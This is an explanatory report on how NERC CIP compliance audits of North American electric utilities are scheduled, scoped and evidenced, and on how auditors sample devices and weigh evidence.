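# How NERC CIP compliance audits gather and judge evidence

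## Who audits electric utilities, and what the audits cover

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory rules on the cyber and physical security of the North American power grid. They apply to companies that own or run power stations, high-voltage lines and the control centres that operate them, but do not cover the local networks that carry electricity to homes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and six regional organisations under it do most of the checking. Their most thorough tool is the compliance audit, in which a team examines a utility's records, questions its staff and makes a finding on each requirement it has chosen to test.

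### The chain of authority

The auditors' authority comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Under section 215, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission, certifies one organisation to develop and enforce reliability standards. FERC certified NERC in 2006. A standard is not binding in the United States until FERC approves it, and FERC can also enforce the standards itself. It approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008, according to *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a yearly FERC staff report on the few audits that FERC leads itself.

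Industry has a large part in drafting the standards, and the process is slow. Ampyx Cyber, a grid-security consultancy, traces one recent case in *CIP-014-4 Approved*. In December 2022 attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 42,000 customers. Within two weeks FERC told NERC to study whether its physical security standard was adequate. A drafting team formed in November 2023, four drafts went through comment periods and industry ballots, NERC's board adopted the new version in June 2026, and FERC approved it that September. Utilities have until 1 October 2028 to comply. Audits therefore tend to test utilities against threats as the industry understood them some years earlier.

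NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to six regional entities: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC, Texas RE and WECC, which covers the West. ReliabilityFirst has about 100 employees and oversees more than 330 registered companies in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to its *Impact Report 2025*. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) reports 492 companies on its US register on 1 May 2026.

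These bodies are not government agencies. ReliabilityFirst's board includes independent directors and executives of power companies, including Exelon and FirstEnergy. Its staff also coach utilities on request, and made 24 such visits on CIP matters in 2025. NERC re-examines a selection of regional audits. For those begun in 2024, its staff checked whether another party could reasonably reach the same conclusions, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025).

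### What the standards govern

The last number in a standard's name is its version, so CIP-007-6 is version 6 of CIP-007. The table lists the versions that auditors can enforce in December 2026 and the replacements that FERC has already approved.

| Standard | What it governs | Enforceable version | Approved, not yet mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Rating systems as high, medium or low impact | 5.1a | 7 and 8 |
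| CIP-003 | Security policies and accountable managers; most rules for low-impact systems | 9 | 10 and 11 |
| CIP-004 | Staff training, background checks, granting and removing access | 7 | 8 |
| CIP-005 | The electronic perimeter around grid networks, and remote access | 7 | 8 |
| CIP-006 | Physical access to cyber systems | 6 | 7.1 |
| CIP-007 | Open ports, patches, malware, logging and passwords | 6 | 7.1 |
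| CIP-008 | Incident response and reporting | 6 | 7.1 |
| CIP-009 | Recovery plans | 6 | 7.1 |
| CIP-010 | Configuration changes and vulnerability assessments | 4 | 5 |
| CIP-011 | Protection of sensitive information about grid systems | 3 | 4.1 |
| CIP-012 | Data passing between control centres | 2 | none |
| CIP-013 | Security risks from suppliers | 2 | 3 |
| CIP-014 | Physical security of the most critical substations | 3 | 4 |
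| CIP-015 | Monitoring of traffic inside the network perimeter | none | 1 and 2 |

A standard is divided into numbered requirements, and most of the technical requirements are divided further into parts. Requirement R4 of CIP-004, for instance, requires a utility to run a documented programme for managing access. Under Part 4.3 of R4, the utility must verify at least once every 15 calendar months that all user accounts and their privileges are correct and are the ones it has determined to be necessary. Each part has a measure, which gives examples of acceptable evidence. For Part 4.3, these include a dated list of accounts, a description of the privileges attached to each role, and dated proof that someone checked them. The measure is guidance, and a utility may prove compliance in another way.

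Part 4.3 lets the utility decide what access is necessary. The auditor can establish that the review took place and that the privileges match the utility's decision, but whether the review would catch a bad account depends on how the utility conducts it. In slides published with Ramlatchan's *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas* (2026), staff of the Midwest Reliability Organization suggested that a quarterly review by hand may be enough at a small company but may fail at a larger one, where the list for a single role can run past ten pages. At a larger company, they would expect software to collect the accounts and several people to review them.

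### Impact ratings

A system's impact rating determines how many requirements it must meet. The utility first identifies its cyber assets, which are programmable electronic devices, including their hardware, software and data. An asset counts if its loss or misuse would harm grid operation within 15 minutes, even if a backup would take over. The utility then groups these assets into systems and rates each system high, medium or low, using criteria attached to CIP-002. A control centre that operates generators with a combined capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more in one interconnection (a single synchronised grid) rates at least medium. Firewalls, login servers and door-badge systems that protect a rated system must meet many of the same requirements.

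Most systems rate low and face far fewer requirements, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). The ratings measure potential harm to the grid from one system at a time. They give little indication of how attractive a system is to an attacker, or of what an attack on many small systems at once could do. Because the utility applies the rating criteria itself, a mistake can remove whole standards from its list of duties before any auditor tests them. For this reason, FERC staff call identification and categorisation the foundation of the standards.

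### The versions approved in 2026

The largest change of 2026 concerns virtualization, the use of software to make one physical machine do the work of several. The enforceable standards were developed around physical devices, and utilities have had trouble applying them to virtual machines. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards in March. They become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter that falls 24 months after the order took effect. A utility may switch early, at six, 12 or 18 months after that effective date, and the first of those dates fell in late November 2026. Until July 2028, an auditor may therefore find neighbouring utilities following different versions of the standards.

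The revised standards focus more on security objectives and less on specific controls, so utilities have more freedom in how they comply and auditors have more to judge. At present, a utility whose equipment cannot meet a requirement applies for a "technical feasibility exception" and must offer compensating measures. Under the new wording, "per system capability", the utility itself decides that the equipment falls short, documents the limit and defends the decision if an auditor asks.

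Utilities wanted this change. They told FERC that some devices, such as satellite clocks and door control panels, cannot comply, and that the approval process delays security work. FERC agreed that exceptions were necessary and that the process needed streamlining. But it rejected the argument that audits would provide enough oversight, because audits alone would not necessarily produce timely information on how many exceptions utilities were taking or what they were doing instead. FERC did not restore advance approval, but it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect reports from every utility that uses an exception, and send FERC an annual summary.

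CIP-003-11 addresses a weakness in the low-impact rating, which is that attackers could coordinate an attack on many small sites. It requires utilities to authenticate remote users, protect their login information in transit and detect malicious communications to or between low-impact sites that have outside connections. Two individual commenters objected that detection without a duty to respond would let intruders stay. FERC declined to add that duty because utilities must already have incident response plans for these systems. FERC's approval took effect on 26 May 2026, but utilities don't have to comply until the end of NERC's implementation period for the standard. CIP-003-9 remains the enforceable version until a successor takes effect.

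CIP-015 is not yet mandatory. It will require utilities to monitor traffic inside their network perimeters, where an intruder who has got past the firewall would move from one machine to another. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* lists the compliance dates. CIP-015-1 becomes mandatory on 1 October 2028 for high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems at control centres that have outside connections. CIP-015-2, which FERC approved in August 2026, replaces it a year later and extends the monitoring to the systems that control electronic and physical access. The last phase takes effect on 1 October 2031. Until 1 October 2028, auditors have no CIP requirement under which to demand this monitoring.

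### How regional entities choose what to audit

An audit covers a selection of requirements. The selection begins with the annual Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP) Implementation Plan. NERC's Rules of Procedure require the plan, and NERC and the regional entities write it together. It lists "risk elements", the subjects that deserve priority that year across all of NERC's standards, and the requirements that belong to each.

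The 2027 plan, released on 1 November 2026, has five risk elements, down from seven in the 2026 plan at the end of that year. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* compares the two. Remote connectivity, supply chain and physical security have merged into a single element called Security. The listed requirements now include CIP-005 R1, on the electronic perimeter, and no longer include CIP-012. Patching (CIP-007 R2) stays. From CIP-004, the plan lists only R6, on access to sensitive information, and not R5, on removing departing staff's access. From CIP-010, it lists R1, on configuration changes, but not R3, on vulnerability assessments. Regional entities may still audit the omitted requirements, and they are not expected to cover every risk element in every audit.

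The regional entity then assesses the individual utility's inherent risk, which depends on what the utility owns and operates. This rating applies to the whole company and is separate from the impact rating of a system. The regional entity next considers how well the utility's internal controls reduce that risk, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. It uses these assessments, the utility's compliance history and any past incidents to draw up a compliance oversight plan, which sets what to examine, how often and by which method. The utility's registered functions, such as operating generators or owning transmission lines, limit what the plan can cover.

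WECC's figures for the 12 months to May 2026 show how much the selection can vary. It gave priority to electronic perimeters and access control in audits and spot checks of high-risk and medium-risk utilities, but not of low-risk ones. To check whether utilities had identified and rated their systems correctly, it mainly audited the high-risk ones and relied on self-certification for the others. Two utilities that both report a clean audit may therefore have been examined on quite different things.

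The Rules of Procedure require an audit at least every three years for companies that balance supply and demand, operate transmission or coordinate reliability over a wide area. Other utilities were customarily audited every six years, but the oversight plan now sets the interval according to risk. Between audits, the regional entity can use a spot check, which is a small audit of one or two risks, or a self-certification, in which the utility assesses its own compliance with selected requirements and submits supporting evidence. From the self-certifications for 2025, WECC concluded that many utilities were poorly supervising the outside contractors who helped protect low-impact systems.

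NERC's mid-year report for 2025 charts its monitoring by type, but its text doesn't include a yearly number of CIP audits. In the first half of 2025, NERC and the regional entities received 863 reports of possible noncompliance across all their standards. Utilities had found nearly 80 per cent of these through their own controls, and audits, spot checks and other methods accounted for the rest. Utilities presumably report some problems themselves because an audit is coming. In the West, self-reports on the CIP standards have risen by half in four years, with patching and physical security prominent among them. The rise could reflect more lapses or better detection, and WECC lists stronger internal controls and new versions of the standards among the possible causes.

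The regional entity announces a planned audit 270 days ahead and sends the formal notification letter 90 days ahead, so the utility has about nine months to put its records in order.

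## From the first request to the finding: worksheets, evidence requests and auditors' judgement

The regional entity spends much of this notice period planning. The utility begins serious work on evidence when the notification package arrives. The package contains a list of the requirements in scope and the forms to fill in.

### The audit calendar

ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Engagement Timelines* (2025) gives the dates for a full audit in its region, counted from the opening presentation, when the auditors begin their sessions with the utility on site or remotely.

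| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 270 days before the opening | ReliabilityFirst tells the utility to expect an audit |
| 255 days before | ReliabilityFirst starts on the compliance oversight plan |
| 170 days before | The audit team reviews the utility's inherent risk and sets the scope |
| 120 days before | ReliabilityFirst sends the notification package |
| 105 days before | The utility returns the evidence request workbook, with its lists of devices, people and other items |
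| 90 days before | The auditors tell the utility which items they have sampled |
| 60 days before | All evidence is due |
| 30 days before | Last day for the utility to object to a member of the audit team |
| Day zero | Opening presentation |
| About 7 to 14 days later | Final status meeting, which ends the evidence review |
| 55 days after that meeting | Draft report goes to the utility |
| 85 days after it | The utility's comments are due |
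| 100 days after it | Exit briefing, and final report to the utility and NERC |

The whole sequence takes a little more than a year. The auditors have the complete file for 60 days before the opening presentation, then spend only a week or two in sessions with the utility, so much of the audit is reading.

Other regions follow much the same order at different intervals. Texas RE also sends its letter 120 days ahead but wants the first evidence at 90 days, according to Espino's slides from that region, *Compliance Monitoring*. *CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned* (Stuetzle, Bilheimer and Elie, 2023) describes a longer exchange at the Northeast Power Coordinating Council. The utility's first submission there is due about 30 days after the notice, and its evidence on the sampled items is due about 90 days after. About two weeks later, the auditors send follow-up questions, which the utility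 has two weeks to answer. Two more rounds can follow, with a week for each answer. These late questions are probably the hardest to prepare for, because they depend on what the auditors noticed in earlier answers.

An older template from the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), the *Audit Notification Letter*, shows roughly what the package contains. It names the auditors and includes their biographies so that the utility can object to anyone with a conflict of interest. The enclosures include the evidence request workbook, the audit worksheets, a questionnaire on the utility's internal compliance programme and a certification form to return before the document review begins. MRO asks for files in their original format, unredacted and not merged with other files. An original spreadsheet can preserve formulas and hidden columns that a PDF copy would lose.

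### The Evidence Request Tool

Regional entities used to write their own information requests, so a utility operating in several regions could receive several different ones. They now share the Evidence Request Tool (ERT), an Excel workbook that a team from NERC and all the regions maintains and normally updates every year. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) covers version 10.

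Every request for evidence in the workbook has an ID made up of the standard, its version, the requirement, the request level and a serial number. For example, CIP-002-5.1a-R1-L1-03 is the third Level 1 request for requirement R1 of CIP-002-5.1a. The utility answers the requests that match the scope of its audit and a few that apply to every audit.

At Level 1, the auditors ask for the utility's written programmes, processes and procedures for the requirements in scope. They also ask the utility to fill in "detail tabs", which are worksheets that list everything of a given type. The auditors draw their samples from these lists. At Level 2, they ask for detailed evidence on the sampled items to see whether the utility did what its procedures describe.

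The rules for configuration records illustrate the difference. At Level 1, the utility supplies its list of devices. At Level 2, under request CIP-010-4-R1-L2-01, it supplies the baseline configuration (the approved record of a device's software and settings) for each sampled device, either as of a date the auditors specify or in its most recent version.

The choice of date matters because the utility learns in advance which items the auditors have picked. In ReliabilityFirst's calendar, it then has 30 days to produce the evidence. It can't go back and carry out a check it missed two years earlier, and it could hide the gap only by forging a record. But it can tidy up whatever the auditors will see in its present state. A list of open network ports made the week before the deadline may therefore not show the machine as an intruder would find it on an ordinary day. Records from a past date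 give the auditors a better view of ordinary days, provided that the utility made them at the time.

### What the detail tabs cover

Version 10 has 13 detail tabs. One lists the utility's sites, such as control centres, substations and power stations. Another lists every cyber asset that belongs to a high-impact or medium-impact system or helps to protect one. Other tabs cover the electronic perimeters around networks, the access points through those perimeters, and physical perimeters, with their doors and types of lock. There are also tabs for laptops and similar devices that staff connect temporarily, removable media such as flash drives, stores of sensitive information, and equipment the utility has reused or thrown away.

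The tab for devices in low-impact systems is optional, and only utilities that have chosen to keep a list of them need to consider it. Since most systems rate low, auditors may have no device list for most of a utility's systems.

The personnel tab has a row for each person who had relevant access during the audit period. The utility enters the person's employer and job title, whether their access changed, and the date of any transfer or departure. For people who left, it also records whether they had electronic access to high-impact systems or knew the login for a shared account. Another column, headed "Had BCSI Access", should concern access to sensitive information about grid systems, but NERC's user guide repeats the description of the electronic access column, apparently by mistake. A utility that followed the guide literally would answer the same question twice, and the auditors would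 find it harder to identify which of the people who left had seen network diagrams or passwords.

In the incident tab, the utility lists each time it activated its incident response plan and marks whether the activation was a test, a response to an attempted compromise, or a response to an incident serious enough to report. NERC's example is a quarterly tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. An intrusion that nobody noticed does not appear in this tab. A short list could mean that few attackers tried, that the utility rarely activates its plan, or that it detects little, and auditors would need other evidence to tell these apart.

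The utility lists its purchases of products and services in the procurement tab, with the vendor's name, the impact rating of the systems involved, and the start and end dates. It also marks any change of vendor.

Some tabs refer to each other, which lets auditors catch mistakes. If a utility places a device inside an electronic perimeter, that perimeter must appear on the perimeter tab. A device the utility has thrown away must appear on the tab for cyber assets. Stuetzle and colleagues list common errors, including devices assigned to perimeters that aren't on the perimeter tab, missing address ranges, and utilities' changes to the workbook itself.

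The auditors can also compare the tabs with other evidence. Under the revised wording in NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V9 to V10 Change Notes* (2026), the utility must supply a network diagram or similar document that identifies all network devices inside each electronic perimeter. The auditors would question a switch that appears in the diagram but not in the device list. Another Level 1 request covers devices that the utility considered but left out when it identified its cyber assets. The utility may answer by explaining its reasoning, and the auditors may ask for more information about particular devices.

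These checks are best at catching inconsistencies. If a technician once attached a modem to a substation controller and told nobody, the modem will probably be missing from the list, the diagram and the explanation. The auditors then can't sample it, though an intruder who dials its number may still find it.

### The record for one cyber asset

The tab for cyber assets has 31 fields for each device. The table groups these fields and gives some of NERC's example entries, which don't all describe the same device.

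| Subject | What the utility enters |
|---|---|
| Identity | Unique ID (Pcc-dac1), manufacturer (Arbiter), model (1202C), operating system or firmware with its version (Windows 11), function (application server) |
| Role under the standards | Impact rating; the grid systems to which the device belongs; whether it is part of such a system, another device on the protected network, or a device that controls electronic or physical access |
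| Location | Site (West Control Center), link to a control centre, physical perimeter (Back Room PSP), electronic perimeter (BCC1) |
| Connections | IP addresses (10.0.25.69); whether the device is on a routable network; whether it has connections that cross the perimeter; dial-up access; interactive remote access; remote access for vendors; whether it serves as the intermediate system through which remote users connect |
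| Dates | When the device came under the CIP standards or ceased to, if this happened during the audit period |
| Responsibility | Responsible utility, regional entities, registered functions |
| Compliance history | ID numbers of open enforcement cases, self-logged problems and technical feasibility exceptions |
| Virtualization | Four fields for future use, on virtual machines and the hardware that they share |

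The connection fields let the auditors look for the devices that an outsider could reach most easily, such as one that accepts both dial-up connections and remote sessions from a vendor. Before Version 10, a utility marked such a field TRUE or left it blank, so a blank could mean "no" or an oversight. The utility must now enter TRUE or FALSE. The entry still reflects what the utility believes about its network, so it will be FALSE if a vendor kept a remote connection that the utility thinks it closed.

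None of the 31 fields covers a device's installed patches, open ports or accounts. The auditors see those only for the devices they sample, and only for the requirements in scope.

The virtualization fields are there because NERC finished version 10 before FERC had approved the virtualization standards. NERC also added requests for those standards, so the workbook already had questions for utilities that switch to them early. NERC warns in the user guide that requests may cover requirements that are not yet enforceable.

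### The Secure Evidence Locker

A completed workbook would be very useful to an attacker. It combines the network addresses, software versions, remote connections and locations of a utility's most important machines with the names of the people who have access to them. NERC calls IP addresses "extremely sensitive" in a footnote to the guide but insists that auditors need them.

Utilities normally upload this material to the ERO Secure Evidence Locker, an online store shared by NERC and the regional entities. ("ERO", for electric reliability organization, is NERC's legal status.) A utility may instead use an approved locker of its own, or follow a separate exception process for material it considers too sensitive to upload. For evidence on the physical security of critical substations, Stuetzle and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a utility could also share the files on a system that let the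 auditors view them directly, or let the auditors log in to one of its computers by remote desktop.

Every upload needs a reference ID that ties it to the audit, the standard and the requirement. The workbook generates these IDs once the regional entity has entered the audit's details. According to the slides, a wrong ID can prolong the audit and force the utility to resubmit the evidence. An auditor can use the IDs to trace a conclusion about one requirement back to particular files, and another reviewer could later do the same.

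### Inside an audit worksheet

The utility must also complete a Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet (RSAW) for each standard in scope. The workbook lists the records to send, and the utility uses the worksheet to argue that those records prove compliance. CIP-007, which covers the security of individual systems, is a useful example because Espino lists it among the standards with the most violations discovered recently. The details below come from NERC's *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for CIP-007-7, a September 2023 draft for a version that preceded the approved 7.1.

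The worksheet's first page identifies the utility, the auditors, the dates and the method (on-site audit, off-site audit or spot check). Fixed text has a blue background, the utility writes in green areas, and the auditors write in white ones. The findings block comes next, although the auditors fill it in last. After that block, the utility names its subject matter experts, the employees who can answer for each requirement.

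The rest of the worksheet uses the same layout for each part of the standard. Part 1.1 of the draft requires a utility to disable or prevent network access that a system doesn't need, "per system capability". In practice this largely means closing unused ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts network connections), since an intruder can try to get in through any open port.

Below the text of the requirement, the worksheet has four areas to complete:

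- The compliance narrative, in which the utility explains briefly and in its own words how it complies.
- The evidence table, with columns for each document's file name, title, version, date, relevant pages or sections, and a description of how it applies. NERC also wants the utility to highlight and bookmark the exact passages.
- A list of the evidence that the audit team reviewed.
- The "Compliance Assessment Approach", a set of steps for the auditors to complete, with space for their notes.

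For Part 1.1, a utility might describe in its narrative how engineers review the ports on every new server. Examples of evidence in the measure include a document that justifies each open port, and a list of ports from configuration files, a command run on the machine or a network scan. An auditor can check the list against the document to find open ports that have no justification. The comparison gives fairly direct evidence about one route an intruder could use, at least for the sampled machines on the day the ports were listed.

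The assessment approach for Part 1.1 has three steps. The auditor verifies that the utility has documented a process for closing unneeded access, that it has implemented the process, and that it has put compensating measures in place where a system cannot close such access. The first two steps largely restate the requirement as something to verify. They don't give a test for whether a port is needed, and they don't specify whether the auditor should accept the utility's own list of ports or watch someone produce a new one. A utility that prepared from the worksheet alone would learn little about how much evidence will satisfy an auditor. The ERT provides some of this information, and NERC presents it as a way for utilities to learn what types of evidence are useful.

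Compliance with Part 1.2, which covers physical ports such as USB sockets, is less closely tied to an intruder's chances of success. The utility must protect unneeded ports against use. Under the measure, it may do so with system configuration, a port lock or signage. A sign may remind an employee not to charge a phone from a control-room computer, but it won't stop an intruder who has reached the machine. The sign may still be acceptable audit evidence for this part.

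### The disclaimer

In a footnote on the worksheet's first page, NERC explains that the examples of evidence are for information and are not a complete list. Following them "does not necessarily constitute compliance", and auditors may request evidence that the worksheet doesn't mention. Auditors must judge compliance by the language of the standard, and if the worksheet conflicts with a FERC order, the order prevails. NERC adds that it may update worksheets less often than standards, so a utility could be working from an outdated form.

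In the third step for Part 1.1, the draft worksheet has the auditor check for compensating measures when a system can't close unneeded access. Part 1.1 mentions no such measures and requires action only "per system capability". A utility could reasonably argue that the worksheet goes beyond the standard, and the disclaimer in the footnote would support it. But under the same disclaimer, a utility that copied every example in the worksheet and still failed to meet the requirement would have no defence.

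This arrangement makes audits less predictable, but it prevents a utility from passing merely by assembling the documents on a published list, and it lets an auditor who suspects a gap keep asking for more evidence.

### How auditors weigh the evidence

Neither the worksheet nor the auditors' handbook, NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2018), contains a formula for deciding whether a utility complies. According to its foreword, the manual doesn't define how to determine compliance and is no substitute for professional judgement, training and experience. The manual takes its framework from the US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which the Government Accountability Office publishes for audits of public programmes.

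The auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a common auditing term for a high level of confidence, short of certainty, that a conclusion is right. In the manual's account of its purpose, NERC gives no percentage for this confidence. It describes the work as giving government, industry and the public reasonable assurance that utilities comply with the standards and promptly correct any violations. The assurance therefore covers compliance, not whether a compliant utility could keep out a capable intruder, which depends on how well the requirements themselves work.

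Espino's slides divide reasonable assurance into sufficiency and appropriateness. Sufficiency is about the quantity of evidence. An auditor who has port lists from two servers out of 400, for example, may not have enough to judge the rest. Appropriateness is about quality, which the Yellow Book breaks down into relevance, validity and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears logically on the question, and valid if it gives a sound basis for measuring what the auditor wants to know. It is reliable if testing it again would give consistent results and the auditor can verify or support it.

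A well-written port policy, for example, is relevant to Part 1.1 but is not a valid measure of how many ports are open. A list of open ports is valid, but it is unreliable if nobody can establish when the utility made it or which machine it came from. More policies would not fix either problem, because a larger amount of evidence does not make up for poor quality.

The Yellow Book also gives general guidance on which evidence is more reliable. What auditors observe or inspect themselves is usually more reliable than what they learn indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Testimony is more reliable when the witness can speak freely, has no stake in the answer and knows the subject well. Evidence from a credible outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the audited organisation's management.

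CIP auditors receive most of their evidence from the utility itself, which puts them at a disadvantage by these criteria. In Texas RE's process, they review the documents, send further requests for information and hold calls with the utility's experts. A table-top session and a site visit follow where applicable. An engineer on a call can explain why a port is open, but has an obvious interest in the outcome. If the auditors watch the engineer log in to a sampled server and list its ports, they know which machine the list describes and when it was made. This demonstration is stronger evidence than the call or a file the utility uploaded two months earlier. It still covers only one machine at one time, and the utility has usually had ample notice.

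On site visits, auditors can also find things that documents leave out, such as an unlisted device in an equipment rack or a door that doesn't close properly. In an off-site audit, they must rely on photographs, diagrams and what people show them on a screen.

### When a record is missing

The utility has to show that it complied. The worksheet requires a narrative and supporting evidence, and the measure for R1 specifies documented processes and evidence that the utility carried them out. An engineer's sincere assurance that the team reviews ports every month may therefore not be enough on its own. The utility can still offer other evidence, such as a work ticket or a system log from the right date.

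If the utility can't produce evidence that it did a task, the auditors often can't tell whether it skipped the task or lost the record, and they may record a potential noncompliance either way. The two cases have very different consequences for security. If every unneeded port on a server is closed, a missing review record doesn't make the server easier to enter. A neat record of a careless review, however, can satisfy an auditor even if the review left an unneeded port open.

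Retention rules complicate this further, because CIP-007-6, the enforceable version, requires a utility to keep evidence for three calendar years. If the previous audit was longer ago than that, the auditors may ask for other evidence that the utility complied throughout the interval. A utility audited every six years could therefore have legitimately discarded detailed records for half of the period, and the auditors would have to judge those years on whatever evidence remained.

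### Findings and the final report

For each requirement, the auditors enter a finding in the worksheet with a summary and a reference to their documentation. "No finding" means they saw no apparent violation in the evidence they examined, and it applies only to the sampled items and the period under review. "Potential noncompliance" means the utility appears to have broken the requirement. The auditors pass it to enforcement staff, who decide whether there was a violation and what should follow, so "potential" reflects the stage of the process as well as any doubt about the facts.

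The worksheet has separate tables for areas of concern, recommendations and positive observations. An area of concern is a practice that doesn't appear to violate a requirement now but could lead to a violation or leave a risk in place. A recommendation is a suggested improvement, and a positive observation is a practice the auditors think worth praising. For example, if all the sampled servers had a justification for every open port but only one employee knew how to run the review, the auditors might record no finding and raise the dependence on that employee as an area of concern. They might recommend that the utility train a second person. If the utility's software also raised an alarm whenever a new port opened, they might note that as a positive observation.

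In these remarks, auditors can point out weaknesses that the standards don't prohibit, and this may be where they come closest to seeing the network as an intruder would. But a utility has no legal duty to act on a recommendation, and enforcement staff have no violation to pursue.

Individual auditors do not make the final decision on their findings. At Texas RE, a Finding Reviews Team examines the findings between the summary and exit briefings. ReliabilityFirst gives the utility 30 days to comment on the draft report, so the utility can correct factual errors or argue that the auditors have misread a requirement.

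ReliabilityFirst prepares a public and a non-public version of the final report. If there are no potential noncompliances, the utility receives both together. Otherwise, it receives the non-public version first and the public one only after ReliabilityFirst has processed all the potential noncompliances.

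## How auditors choose samples, and what a clean sample proves

A large utility can have thousands of devices under the CIP standards, with years of records for each, so its auditors examine a sample. Their method goes back to NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015), which covers all of NERC's standards, not only those on cybersecurity. The handbook sets out sample sizes and several ways of choosing the items. Auditors may depart from this guidance if they record their reasons in their working papers.

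By 2018, NERC had moved the text into its Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual as a chapter called the Sampling Guide. Version 5 of the manual, last revised in February 2021, kept the methods, sample sizes and default settings almost word for word, so the sizes below held from 2015 until at least 2021. NERC may have changed them since. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) links to version 8, and its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) announces version 9. CIP auditors still take their sampling method from the manual, according to NERC's January 2026 guide to the Evidence Request Tool.

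### Table A

NERC puts the sample sizes in a one-page table, Table A.

| What the auditors draw from | Number on the list | Number they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Primary population: sites or groups, such as substations, power stations or electronic perimeters | 1 to 8 | All |
| | 9 or more | 8 |
| Dependent population (items within the chosen sites, such as relays, routers or firewalls) or independent population (items drawn straight from one list, such as outages or daily reports) | 1 to 9 | All |
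| | 10 to 19 | 9 |
| | 20 to 40 | 16 |
| | 41 to 100 | 23 |
| | 101 to 1,000 | 29 |
| | 1,001 or more | 33 |
| Physical visits to sites | 1 to 4 | All |
| | 5 or more | 4, or fewer if distance or time is a problem |

The sample grows much more slowly than the list and stops at 33, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how common failures are. The accuracy of that estimate depends mainly on how many devices the auditors examine, so 33 work about as well for a list of 50,000 as for one of 2,000. But as the list grows, auditors are less likely to pick any particular device.

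The form on which auditors record a sample has four default settings. The confidence level is 95 per cent, which means that if auditors drew many samples by the same method, about 95 in 100 would give a range that contains the true figure. The margin of error is 10 per cent, or ten percentage points on either side of the estimate. The "desired precision" is also 10 per cent, but the handbook's glossary describes a 10 per cent precision band as five points on either side, so these two settings don't quite agree. The expected rate of occurrence, the auditors' guess at how common the thing they are counting will be, is 0.5 per cent.

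That low guess matters because an auditor with no idea how many devices break a rule would need a sample of about 96 to estimate the share to within ten points (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²). Samples of 29 or 33 come close to that accuracy only if failures are rare. If one device in 200 breaks the rule, a sample of 29 will contain no failures about 86 per cent of the time. If auditors find three failures in 29, their best estimate of the failure rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 per cent.

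### Ways to draw the items

In a simple random sample, any set of 29 devices is as likely to come up as any other. This keeps the auditors' preferences out of the choice, but an unlucky draw can miss a whole class of equipment.

Stratified sampling deals with this problem. The auditors divide the list into groups of similar items, called strata, and draw from each group separately. NERC's example is a utility with ten substations, three at 345 kilovolts and seven at 230. If the auditors chose four of the ten at random, they would miss the 345-kilovolt group about one time in six. Drawing from each group prevents this. In a CIP audit, the groups might be firewalls, servers and relays.

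In systematic sampling, the auditors choose a random starting point near the top of the list and then take items at a fixed interval, which is the size of the list divided by the size of the sample. The method suits databases, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a repeating pattern. For example, if a utility lists five devices for each substation and always puts the firewall first, auditors using an interval of five would draw either only firewalls or none at all.

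In judgmental sampling, auditors choose items that pose more risk to the grid or have a history of problems.

NERC describes attribute-based sampling as starting from how often a control operates. A daily control operates about 30 times a month, so auditors examine 30 instances. If there are fewer than 30 instances, they test one for each day, and if there are fewer than ten, they test them all. For an automated control, such as a password configuration, NERC allows a sample of one.

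Presumably, the reasoning is that software applies the same rule every time, so one correct result shows that the rule is right. This argument works when one server sends the same setting to every machine. It fails if a machine never received the setting, perhaps because an engineer exempted it during testing and forgot to reverse the change. An intruder could exploit that machine. Before relying on a sample of one, the auditors would need evidence that the control covers every device.

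### Drawing in stages

For large populations, NERC describes two-stage sampling. The auditors first choose eight substations at random and ask for a list of the relevant devices at those eight. They then draw a sample from that list, using the sample sizes in Table A. The utility doesn't have to list the devices at its other substations.

This saving matters less in a CIP audit, because the utility already lists all its high-impact and medium-impact devices in the Evidence Request Tool. In NERC's worked example for CIP-007, written for an older version of the standard, auditors draw a single sample from the full device list. For each sampled device, they ask for security test results, open ports, patch records, malware protection, account logs, password settings and event logs. They can use the same devices for CIP-005 and CIP-009, with adjustments.

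When auditors use one sample for many requirements, they examine a few machines thoroughly. They may notice, for instance, that a server with a late patch also has an unexplained open port. But none of these checks cover a device outside the sample. Drawing a separate sample for each requirement would cover more devices but show less about each one.

Auditors can also sample dates. If they leave the date field of a Level 2 request blank, the utility must supply evidence for the whole monitoring period. NERC also lets them draw further samples from some Level 2 answers.

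### Secret seeds and spare items

RAT-STATS, from the audit office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, is the software NERC mentions most often for random draws. The auditor enters a number, called the seed, and the software uses it to calculate a sequence of picks. The same seed and list produce the same picks. A utility that knew the seed could predict which devices would be picked, so auditors vary the seed and choose it confidentially. They record it on the sampling form, and a reviewer could later repeat the draw to confirm that nobody had swapped an awkward item for an easier one.

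The secrecy protects the draw only until the auditors announce it, which in ReliabilityFirst's calendar is 30 days before the evidence is due.

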